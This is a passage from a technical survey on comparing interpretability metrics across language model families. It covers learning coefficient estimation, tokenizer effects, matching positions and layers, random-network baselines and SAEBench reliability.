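With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region with loss below $\epsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. This is half the number of weights, as at any ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. With a loss of $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the region spreads out along both axes and $\lambda = 1/4$, so the same number of weights can be specified far less precisely. Neural networks have many such flat directions, so counting parameters overstates their complexity.

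Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when the weights move around near $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. The expectation runs over random weights drawn with probability proportional to

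$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n}{\ln n}L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

which favours weights that have low loss and lie close to $w^*$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how close. To draw the samples, they take gradient steps on small batches of data and add random noise to each step. With a million samples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. On deep linear networks, where theory supplies the right answer, the estimates come out accurate.

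Unlike effective rank, the LLC doesn't depend on the coordinates. A smooth invertible change of variables multiplies small volumes by a factor that, close to $w^*$, stays between two positive constants, so it can change $c$ but not the exponent. In the disc example, replacing $w_1$ with $3u$ turns the disc into an ellipse of area $\pi\epsilon/3$, and $\lambda$ is still 1. The matrix $M$ from the start of this section also changes the weights invertibly, so it doesn't change the LLC either.

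The estimator needs more care because its $\gamma$ term measures distance in whatever coordinates the weights use. A common test rescales ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the function the same, but it changes some older measures of how flat the loss is around a solution. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) report that their estimates don't change under this rescaling when they suitably adjust the step size for each weight.

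Added width can change the LLC even if the model's function stays the same. Suppose a network gains a unit with one incoming weight $v$ and one outgoing weight $u$, and the unit does nothing because $u = 0$. If moving these weights adds $(uv)^2$ to the loss, independently of all the others, the LLC rises by 1/2. Half the parameter count rises by 1, so the LLC is less sensitive to unused width than that measure, but still affected by it.

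The larger obstacle is that $\lambda$ depends on the loss and the data distribution as well as the network. Both Lau and colleagues and Furman and Lau stress the dependence on data. For a language model, the loss is the average error in predicting the next token, so $\lambda$ also depends on the tokenizer. Multiplying the loss by a constant to convert its units would change $c$ but not $\lambda$. A different tokenizer, however, changes which predictions the model makes and how many of them a given text contains.

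A researcher comparing two model families can measure each on its own training data or both on the same text. Using each family's own data matches the definition, but a difference in $\lambda$ may then come from the data instead of the models, and many developers who release weights keep their training data private. Using the same text removes the difference in data, but then neither model's weights are likely to be at a minimum of the loss. The random steps may reach nearby weights with lower loss, which makes the bracket in the estimator negative. The estimate is then also negative, which makes no sense for the exponent of a shrinking volume.

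Training settings affect the LLC even when the data and architecture are the same. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a dataset of small pictures while varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum, which control the steps training takes. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower LLCs, meaning simpler models, and better test accuracy. Among language models of increasing size, though, one would expect more capable models to have higher LLCs because they have learned more. If both patterns hold, ranking models from different families by LLC doesn't consistently rank them by capability unless their training settings are similar.

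They also had no known true values to check the ResNet18 estimates against. For such networks, they advise comparing LLC values between models with a shared context, for example models that differ in only one training setting.

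## Matching text positions and layers between models

A language model produces one hidden state per token at every layer, so a 500-token text run through a 32-layer model gives 16,000 of them. Anyone computing an internal metric has to choose which ones to use, and within one model that choice is mostly a matter of convention. Across model families, the 40th token may fall at a different place in the text and the 10th layer may perform different computations, so the choice can create an apparent difference between families or hide a real one.

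### Per token and per byte

The sentence "The cat outgrew its basket." takes up 27 bytes, one for each character, including spaces and punctuation. Suppose tokenizer A splits it into six tokens, the five words and the full stop. Tokenizer B splits it into eight, because it divides "outgrew" into "out" and "grew", and "basket" into "bas" and "ket". Suppose also that two models, one with each tokenizer, both give the whole sentence a probability of $2^{-24}$, and that each has an SAE with an L0 of 50.

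| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 | 8 |
| Total loss | 24 bits | 24 bits |
| Loss per token | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Loss per byte | 0.89 bits | 0.89 bits |
| L0 per token | 50 | 50 |
| Latent activations in the sentence | 300 | 400 |
| Latent activations per byte | 11.1 | 14.8 |

The models predict the sentence equally well, but the second has a lower loss per token because it spreads the same 24 bits over more tokens. Splitting text into more tokens also lowers average entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, because it adds positions that are easy to predict. After "bas", for example, "ket" is nearly certain. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so some surveys divide entropy by that value.

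The standard remedy for loss is to convert it to bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, where $|T|$ is the number of tokens, $|B|$ the number of bytes and $L$ the average loss per token in natural-log units:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{|T|}{|B|}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Whether to convert L0 to a count per byte as well depends on the question. The capacity results in the previous section concern how many features one hidden state holds at once, so L0 per token is the right count for them. L0 per byte comes closer to measuring how many active latents it takes to describe a text, and by that measure the second SAE uses a third more. This count is still imperfect, because a latent for "this text is in English" may fire at every token and so be counted more often when the tokenizer splits the text into more tokens.

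Bits per byte also depends on the tokenizer. A model may give some probability to "bas" followed by "ket" even though its tokenizer always produces "basket", and the metric does not count that probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists bits per byte as tokenizer-independent, and many papers repeat this. *Paloma* (2023) describes it more cautiously as the best compromise.

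Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the claim on untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. If tokenizer A has 131,072 possible tokens (17 bits each) and tokenizer B has 32,768 (15 bits each), the untrained models need 102 and 120 bits for the cat sentence, or 3.8 and 4.4 bits per byte. The model with tokenizer A therefore scores better before any training. On real English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

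They also prove that no metric can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, two models that make the same predictions get the same score, and untrained models get the same score whatever tokenizer they use. Bits per byte lacks the third, which is probably the right one to give up for forecasting, since a tokenizer and its model always work as a pair.

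However, the link between bits per byte and capability is weak. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 versions of one 24-layer network, which differed in their tokenizers, and compared their bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with their scores on those benchmarks. The correlations ran from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a useful measure would give strongly negative ones. Weak correlations are partly to be expected, because the models were similar in ability and their scores were noisy. But on multiple-choice questions, they also found a cause. The loss on a correct answer is the sum of the loss from producing any of the listed options and the loss from picking the right one. Accuracy depends only on the second part, but across 49 trained models the first part accounted for most of the difference between tokenizers.

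Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a problem with a rival measure, which compares each model's loss with that of a simple word-frequency model. Tao and colleagues had defended it with a reported correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. That figure came from runs of several model sizes, and larger models do better on both measures. Once Schaeffer and Koyejo removed each size's average, the correlation fell to 0.057. Pooling internal metrics across model sizes risks the same mistake, because many of them depend on model size.

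### Which token to read

Most language models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state reflects only the text up to the end of that token. At the end of "basket", both models in the example have processed the same 26 characters. The second model also has a hidden state at the end of "bas", partway through the word, but the first model has no state to match it.

The simplest alignment is to choose a word or span and take the hidden state at its last token. Both models have then read the same text, but this discards whatever they stored only at earlier tokens. Averaging over the span keeps some of that information but blurs it, and a word that one tokenizer splits into four tokens gets four times the weight of a single-token word. A third method is to record which characters each token covers and keep every position where both tokenizers end a token. This yields many matched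 pairs, which researchers need when they train one dictionary jointly on two models. However, it loses the positions inside words, and each added model family leaves fewer shared boundaries.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ways of probing a text in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted probes to separate true answers from false ones and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. In one variant they fitted the probe at the last token, applied it to every token of the answer and kept the highest score. In another they averaged the hidden states before fitting the probe.

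| Truthfulness probe, AUROC | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Average over tokens | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Highest score over tokens | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Gemma ranks first when the probe's score is taken from the last token, and Llama ranks first when the highest score across tokens is used, so the choice of method changes the order of the families. The highest-score method is a harsh test because the probe was not trained on hidden states from the middle of an answer. For sentiment in reviews, averaging over tokens did slightly better than using the last token in all three models, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over the whole review.

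Older work on word-level grammar finds larger effects. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) reports that probing the last piece of a word almost always works better than probing the first, by a factor of eight for grammatical case in Finnish nouns in the lower layers, and that the gap shrinks in higher layers. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes on the last piece averaged 82.6% in a model that reads word pieces and 82.9% in one that reads single bytes, against 75.3% and 76.4% for probes on the average over pieces. The choice of position changed the results by six or seven points, while the two models differed by about one at most. The last position isn't always better, though. *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that in a translation model that reads characters, probes identified parts of speech with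 94.8% accuracy from the average and 88.2% from the last position.

The first token can also distort averages over a whole text. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) averaged each passage's hidden states and measured the similarity between a model's layers as a percentage gap below a theoretical reference. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer puts a start marker before every text, and the hidden state there grows to about 310 times the usual length. Llama's gap was 24% with the marker included, close to the Pythia models' 23–28%, and 41% without it, in line with the OLMo-2 models' 40–41%. Scaling every token's hidden state to the same length, or leaving out the first token, moved Gemma-3-12B from 17% above the reference to at least 27% below it.

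### Which layer to read

Matching layers by absolute index (layer 10 with layer 10) fails when the models' depths differ much. For example, layer 30 is near the end of Llama-3.1-8B but before the middle of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. The usual replacement is relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, give the broadest evidence for matching layers by relative depth. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models from five developers and recorded each layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. For every layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours among the other texts, then measured how much these neighbours overlapped between layers of different models. This method can compare models with different widths and tokenizers. For every pair of models,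 the overlap was higher between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers.

Matching layers lie at only roughly the same relative depth. In Wolfram and Schein's opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of ten neighbours, though they lie 31% and 48% of the way through their models. Wolfram and Schein also observe that the first 15 to 20 layers tend to correspond almost one to one, even between models of very different depth, while the smaller model's middle layers correspond to a longer run of layers in the larger model. If the one-to-one pattern held exactly, layer 15 of the 32-layer Mistral-7B would match layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B, whereas matching by relative depth would give layer 37 or 38. The pattern also changes with the input, and is weaker or different on some texts that are unlike web pages.

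In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5 14B and found that layers at the same relative depth predict each other best. Their method requires a shared tokenizer, so the evidence comes from a single model family.

Another option is to match layers by stage of processing. Csordás and colleagues summarise one account with four stages: assembling tokens into words, building features, forming predictions and sharpening them. To find where each stage begins, researchers would need a landmark, such as the layer where intrinsic dimension peaks or the model's "effective depth".

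### Effective depth as a landmark

Effective depth is roughly the number of layers before a model begins mainly refining its prediction for the current token. The term goes back to Csordás and colleagues, who found that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mainly do this refinement. These layers change the hidden state much less than earlier ones, and skipping them hardly affects later tokens.

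Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in twelve models built on Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These included base models, assistants and versions trained for long reasoning. They used three definitions. The first compares the direction of each layer's change with the direction of the hidden state, and marks where layers switch from cancelling what is already there to reinforcing it. The other two turn an intermediate hidden state directly into a next-token prediction. One marks where its divergence from the final prediction falls below half the maximum, and the other where the two top-five lists first overlap by more than 0.3. Their results for the assistant versions on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are typical:

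| Model | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Divergence halved | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Each value is the effective depth divided by the total number of layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that this ratio stays roughly constant across model sizes, and that neither reasoning training nor harder problems raise it much.

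This evidence only weakly supports matching layers by relative depth. The twelve models come from one family and have only three different depths. On the divergence measure, the 1.5B and 7B models differ by 0.14 although both have 28 layers, and the only larger gap is 0.16, between the 1.5B and 32B models. The three definitions place the landmark anywhere from 58% to 97% of the way through the layers, and in one reasoning model the divergence measure gave 7% on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues describe the measures as somewhat unstable. Even a constant ratio would match only one point between models, which is little evidence that layers at other depths, such as 30%, correspond.

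Gahtan and colleagues' metric is also called effective depth, but it counts how many distinct states the sequence of layers amounts to. This count is between 1.15 and 2.3 for models with 7 billion parameters or more, whatever their depth. The ratio of this count to the total number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between trained models and copies with random weights, so the architecture largely determines it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio tended to score higher on MMLU (a correlation of −0.90 over five models). Comparisons across families gave mixed results, so there is little reason to trust the Qwen3.5 relation for Llama.

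### The cost of taking the best layer

Many researchers avoid matching layers by computing a score at every layer and reporting the highest. This favours deeper models, because noise inflates the highest score more when there are more layers. Suppose that two models, one with 12 layers and one with 80, have the same true probe score at every layer, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise were independent between layers, the highest score would be about 0.016 too high on average for the 12-layer model and about 0.024 too high for the 80-layer model. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real difference is smaller.

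Studies of similarity between models search over pairs of layers, which makes the number of attempts much larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that if two models are unrelated and $M$ is the number of layer pairs, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance similarity, $\sigma$ bounds its spread and $C$ is a constant. Two 28-layer models have 784 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400.

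Their correction estimates what the search would find by chance. Take the hidden states of both models on the same texts, and shuffle the order of the texts in the second model, with the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute the similarity of every layer pair and keep the maximum. After 200 or so shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes a threshold $\tau$, and the corrected score is

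$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},$$

or zero if the observed maximum $s$ is below $\tau$. A maximum of 0.5 becomes 0.375 for a pair of models with $\tau = 0.2$, but only 0.29 for a deeper or wider pair with $\tau = 0.3$. The shuffling has to cover the whole search. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before correction, a common similarity measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation was 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, like the one Wolfram and Schein used, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The correction removes the effects of width as well as depth, so depth accounts for only part of the fall in CKA's correlation. *What Converges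 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

For probes, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search over layers. This shows whether the best score beats chance, but it is less useful for comparing two models that both score around 0.96, where scores are less noisy than they are near chance. In that case, it is better to choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another. Searching the same number of candidate layers in each model removes most of the remaining bias from the search.

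Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of about 0.44 in advance for their main results, and also examined ten depths per model, from 1/8 to 7/8. They picked the best layer on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other half. Their fixed layer scored within 0.006 of that layer for every model and concept. The choice of layer could still have changed a comparison of families. On truthfulness, Llama scored 0.958 to Gemma's 0.947 at a depth of 0.375, but 0.960 to Gemma's 0.968 at 0.44.

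### A protocol to fix in advance

The following rules are based on these results. A researcher should write down the rules and the code before computing any score on the models being compared, and should use other models to settle any unclear points.

1. Store the texts as plain strings and mark each word or span by its character offsets. End every text at a word boundary.
2. Read the hidden state at the token that ends exactly where the span ends. If any model's tokenizer has a token that runs across that boundary, drop the item for all models.
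3. Follow each tokenizer's own rule on start markers, but never read the marker itself or include it in an average.
4. Count layers in one way, with the first layer after the embedding as layer 1, and read the layer nearest to 0.44 of the depth. For 28, 32, 48 and 80 layers that gives layers 12, 14, 21 and 35.
5. As a check, repeat the measurement at nine other relative depths between 1/8 and 7/8 and with an average over the span, scaling every token's hidden state to the same length first. If the order of the families changes between 3/8 and 5/8 of the depth, or between the two ways of reading the span, report that the metric doesn't order them.
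6. If the question requires the best layer, search only those ten depths, choose on one half of the texts and report the other half. For similarity between models, shuffle the texts and repeat the entire search each time.
7. Report loss in bits per byte. Give L0 both per token and per byte, together with each tokenizer's average number of bytes per token on the texts used.

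## Testing the measuring tools on random networks and known answers

Even when researchers match text positions and layers across models, a probe score or feature count may depend more on the probe, the SAE or the random seed than on the model. They can check this by repeating a measurement with a new seed, measuring random networks that have learned nothing, and testing their tools on artificial data whose features they know.

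### Probe scores

A probe that guesses gets 50% right on a question with two equally common answers and about 17% on one with six, so an accuracy of 90% means more with six classes than with two. Chance correction puts both on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Probe accuracy can be corrected for chance by subtracting chance accuracy and dividing by one minus chance accuracy. An accuracy of 90% then becomes 0.80 with two equally common classes and 0.88 with six. Chance is higher when the classes are unequal. If 80% of the test sentences are true, a probe that always predicts "true" gets 80%, so an accuracy of 90% corrects to only 0.5. Gröger and colleagues' correction for similarity scores has the same form, but uses a threshold from shuffled texts in place of chance.

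If every model family is scored on the same test, this correction can't change their order, because it subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same number. It can change the order when a researcher averages several tests. Suppose family A scores 90% on a two-class test and 70% on a six-class test, while family B scores 84% and 78%. B has the higher raw average, 81% to 80%. After correction, A has the higher average, 0.72 to 0.71.

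Control tasks address memorisation, which chance correction does not. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If two probes both score 97% on the real tags, but one scores 70% on the random tags and the other 92%, their selectivities are 27 and 5 points.

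Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Selectivity can also differ between model families for reasons unrelated to how well they represent the property being probed. Probes on wider models memorise random tags more easily, so their selectivity will tend to be lower at equal accuracy on the real task. Tokenizers also affect selectivity. If a tokenizer cuts "basket" into "bas" and "ket", the hidden state at "ket" has to encode the whole word, using information from earlier tokens. A model that does this poorly would get a low control score and a high selectivity. The method also depends on the same words appearing in training and test. With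 sentence labels such as true or false, the test sentences are all new, so the control score is about 50% and selectivity is accuracy minus 50 points.

Description-length probing, from Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measures how much data a probe needs as well as how good it gets. Imagine that two people have the same hidden states and one of them wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender splits the labels into blocks. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes, since neither person has a probe yet. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. If the $i$-th block ends at label $t_i$, and there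 are $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The table works through invented numbers for 2,000 sentences with two classes.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label, model A | Bits per label, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
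| 1–125 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 126–250 | 125 labels | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 251–500 | 250 labels | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 labels | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 labels | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 875 bits | 763 bits |

Sending the labels without a probe takes 2,000 bits. With 1,000 training labels the two probes are equally good, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them, even though the property is easier to learn from model B. Voita and Titov found that description length agreed with control tasks and was more stable than accuracy.

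Bits are a convenient unit for comparing families because the probes for every family encode the same labels. But the total depends on the type of probe, its penalty and the sizes of the blocks. If a wider model's probe needs more data, the early blocks take more bits to encode, so description length includes the effect of width. That makes sense if the forecaster wants to measure how easily a probe can read the labels from the representation.

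### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A random network has the same architecture as a trained model but random weights. A metric for what a model has learned should be much lower for the random network than for the trained model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal model and on four altered versions:

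- the model before its first training step, which Pythia's developers had published;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer);
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word looked different each time.

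Heap and colleagues' main metric was automated interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. A language model then uses the description to judge which marked tokens in other texts activate the latent. The researchers did this for 100 latents per SAE and scored the judgments by AUROC.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the random-weight versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The random-weight versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise version on reconstruction metrics. In the smallest models, the random-weight versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap shrank as model size increased. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that automated interpretability distinguished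 trained from random networks.

Some of this structure may come from the text. If a token's vector is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$ with a sparse $z$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is also a sum of a few directions. An SAE can recover these directions even though the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can make its inputs easier to describe sparsely, but they don't know which effect explains the transformer results.

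The effect of model size is a bigger problem for forecasting. Automated interpretability scores rose with size in every version except the one that received noise, so some of the rise does not come from learning. Heap and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 latents per dimension of model width, or 32,768 latents for the 70-million-parameter model and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. They suspect that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to describe. A forecaster who pooled these scores across sizes could find a good correlation with capability that came mostly from dictionary size.

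One measure, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, did separate the versions. It was calculated from the texts that activated the latent most. A latent that responds only to the token "the" has an entropy of zero. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. However, the version that received noise had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy does not prove that a model has learned anything. The measure also depends on the tokenizer. A latent for the word "basket" has an entropy of zero if the word is one token, and 1 bit if it is two tokens with equal activation.

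Heap and colleagues studied only Pythia models. They claim that a high average score is poor evidence of learned features, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

### SAEBench's check on a random model

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. It came with eight metrics and more than 200 SAEs to try them on. Most of the disagreement about reliability concerns the following metrics.

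| Metric | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trains a probe on only the $k$ latents most related to a concept and reports its accuracy |
| sae-probes | Does the same on 113 datasets instead of 5, and tunes the probe's penalty for each |
| Automated interpretability | Tests whether a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a probe on biased data, such as biographies where every professor is male and every nurse female, then switches off the $N$ latents most related to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears |
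| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switches off the $N$ latents most important to one class's probe, and compares the accuracy lost by that probe with the loss for the other classes' probes |
| RAVEL | Changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same |

Karvonen and colleagues trained one set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and another on the same model before training. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and trained on about 100 million tokens. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR), and slightly better on automated interpretability. But the SAEs on the untrained model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

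Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a failure of TPP. They designed these metrics to compare SAEs on one model, and TPP and SCR measure changes relative to the starting accuracy of that model's own probes. On the sparse probing tasks, a probe on the full hidden state reached 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. This difference is a good reason not to compare TPP across models, but it doesn't explain why the random model scored higher. A probe that starts at 84% has less room to fall before it reaches chance, which should lower its TPP score. Perhaps the random model's probes rely on a few latents tied to single words, and switching those off does more targeted damage. That would fit Heap and colleagues' entropy results, but nobody has tested it.

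Karvonen and colleagues' results for automated interpretability are slightly more favourable than Heap and colleagues', possibly because the methods differ. Karvonen and colleagues' judge decides which whole sequences activate a latent, while Heap and colleagues' main test uses individual marked tokens.

The whole-sequence score also has a high baseline. SAEBench tests each latent on 14 sequences, of which 10 are random and 4 come from texts that activate it. A judge that answered "no" every time would score about 0.71 if none of the random sequences activated the latent. If scores are rescaled so that this baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, a typical score of 0.84 becomes 0.44.

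Random test texts cause a different problem for latents that are rarely active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no activation, so it can't test the latent's description. SAEBench avoids this by including activating texts, but it still gives every sampled latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang found that in a typical SAE the ten most frequently active latents account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The latents that contribute the most activation are also less interpretable than the rest, and an equal-weight average over 1,000 random latents will mostly leave them out.

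### What subtracting a random baseline would fix

An obvious response is to measure a copy of each model with random weights and subtract its score from the original's. Anyone who has a model's weights can make this copy by replacing them with random numbers, even if the developer never published the untrained model.

Subtracting a random copy's score would remove what the architecture, tokenizer and test texts contribute without any training, as long as that contribution simply adds to the learned part. In the invented example from the first section, families A and B had the same units but baselines of 1 and 4. If a random copy has zero capability, its score is its family's baseline, so subtracting it puts both families on the same scale.

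Many real metrics have a ceiling, which complicates comparison with a random baseline. Suppose a probe's score rises from 84% on the random copy to 94% on the trained model in family A, and from 70% to 85% in family B. Subtraction gives 10 points for A and 15 for B. Using the random score in place of chance in the correction formula gives 0.63 for A and 0.50 for B, which reverses the order. The random baseline doesn't show which calculation is right.

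A random copy also does not reflect the training recipe, so if one developer's choice of data or learning rate raises a metric without raising capability, subtracting the random copy's score does not remove that part of the family effect. The method of randomising matters too. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the trained model's means and variances gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's own starting weights did. Subtraction also adds noise. If the two scores have independent errors of the same size, the error of their difference is about 40% larger.

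Some metrics have no useful value on a random network. Loss recovered, a common reconstruction metric, measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's output replaces the hidden states, and a random network has no predictive ability to preserve. If training lowers a metric, as it apparently did for TPP, subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's gives a negative number, and a forecaster would have to decide whether a more negative value means more capability.

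### Repeating the measurement

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the SAEBench metrics in the table above. He first ran each of them five times on the same SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The SAE has about 65,000 latents. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable gap |
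|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

If two SAEs are each measured once, noise alone would make their measurements differ by more than the value in the last column only 5% of the time. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the threshold is $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93s$.

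The percentage variation is largest where the score itself is near zero. At other settings, TPP's variation reached 39% on this SAE and 42% on a smaller one. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability are quite repeatable by comparison, and averaging several runs could reduce their noise further.

However, a repeatable score can still be hard to compare across families. Chanin repeated the test on a smaller SAE for Gemma-2-2B and on SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. He did this to check the noise, but the averages also show how the metrics behave across model families.

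| Metric | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.724 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.868 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.121 | 0.128 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.127 | 0.337 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most capable of the three models and GPT-2 small is by far the least capable, but no row of the table ranks them in that order. GPT-2 small has the highest automated interpretability score, and Llama has the lowest TPP score by a wide margin. The SAEs come from different projects and read different layers, so we can't tell from the table whether the models or the SAEs cause these gaps. On SCR, the two Gemma-2-2B SAEs differ by 0.113, about twice the gap between the larger one and Llama's, so the choice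 of SAE alone makes a big difference. The sae-probes score hardly changes between the Gemma SAEs, which makes it the most promising of the four metrics.

In the original SAEBench study, Karvonen and colleagues also found that results varied by model. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that a small subset of latents works on its own, had a clear advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but none in Pythia-160M. The researchers think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work well.

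Chanin next asked whether the metrics can tell similar SAEs apart. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, each with three seeds, and scored nine snapshots from every run. He then split each metric's variance into the shares due to the variant, the training seed and fluctuation between snapshots. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share almost never exceeded 20%, so he used 20% as the threshold for a clear difference.

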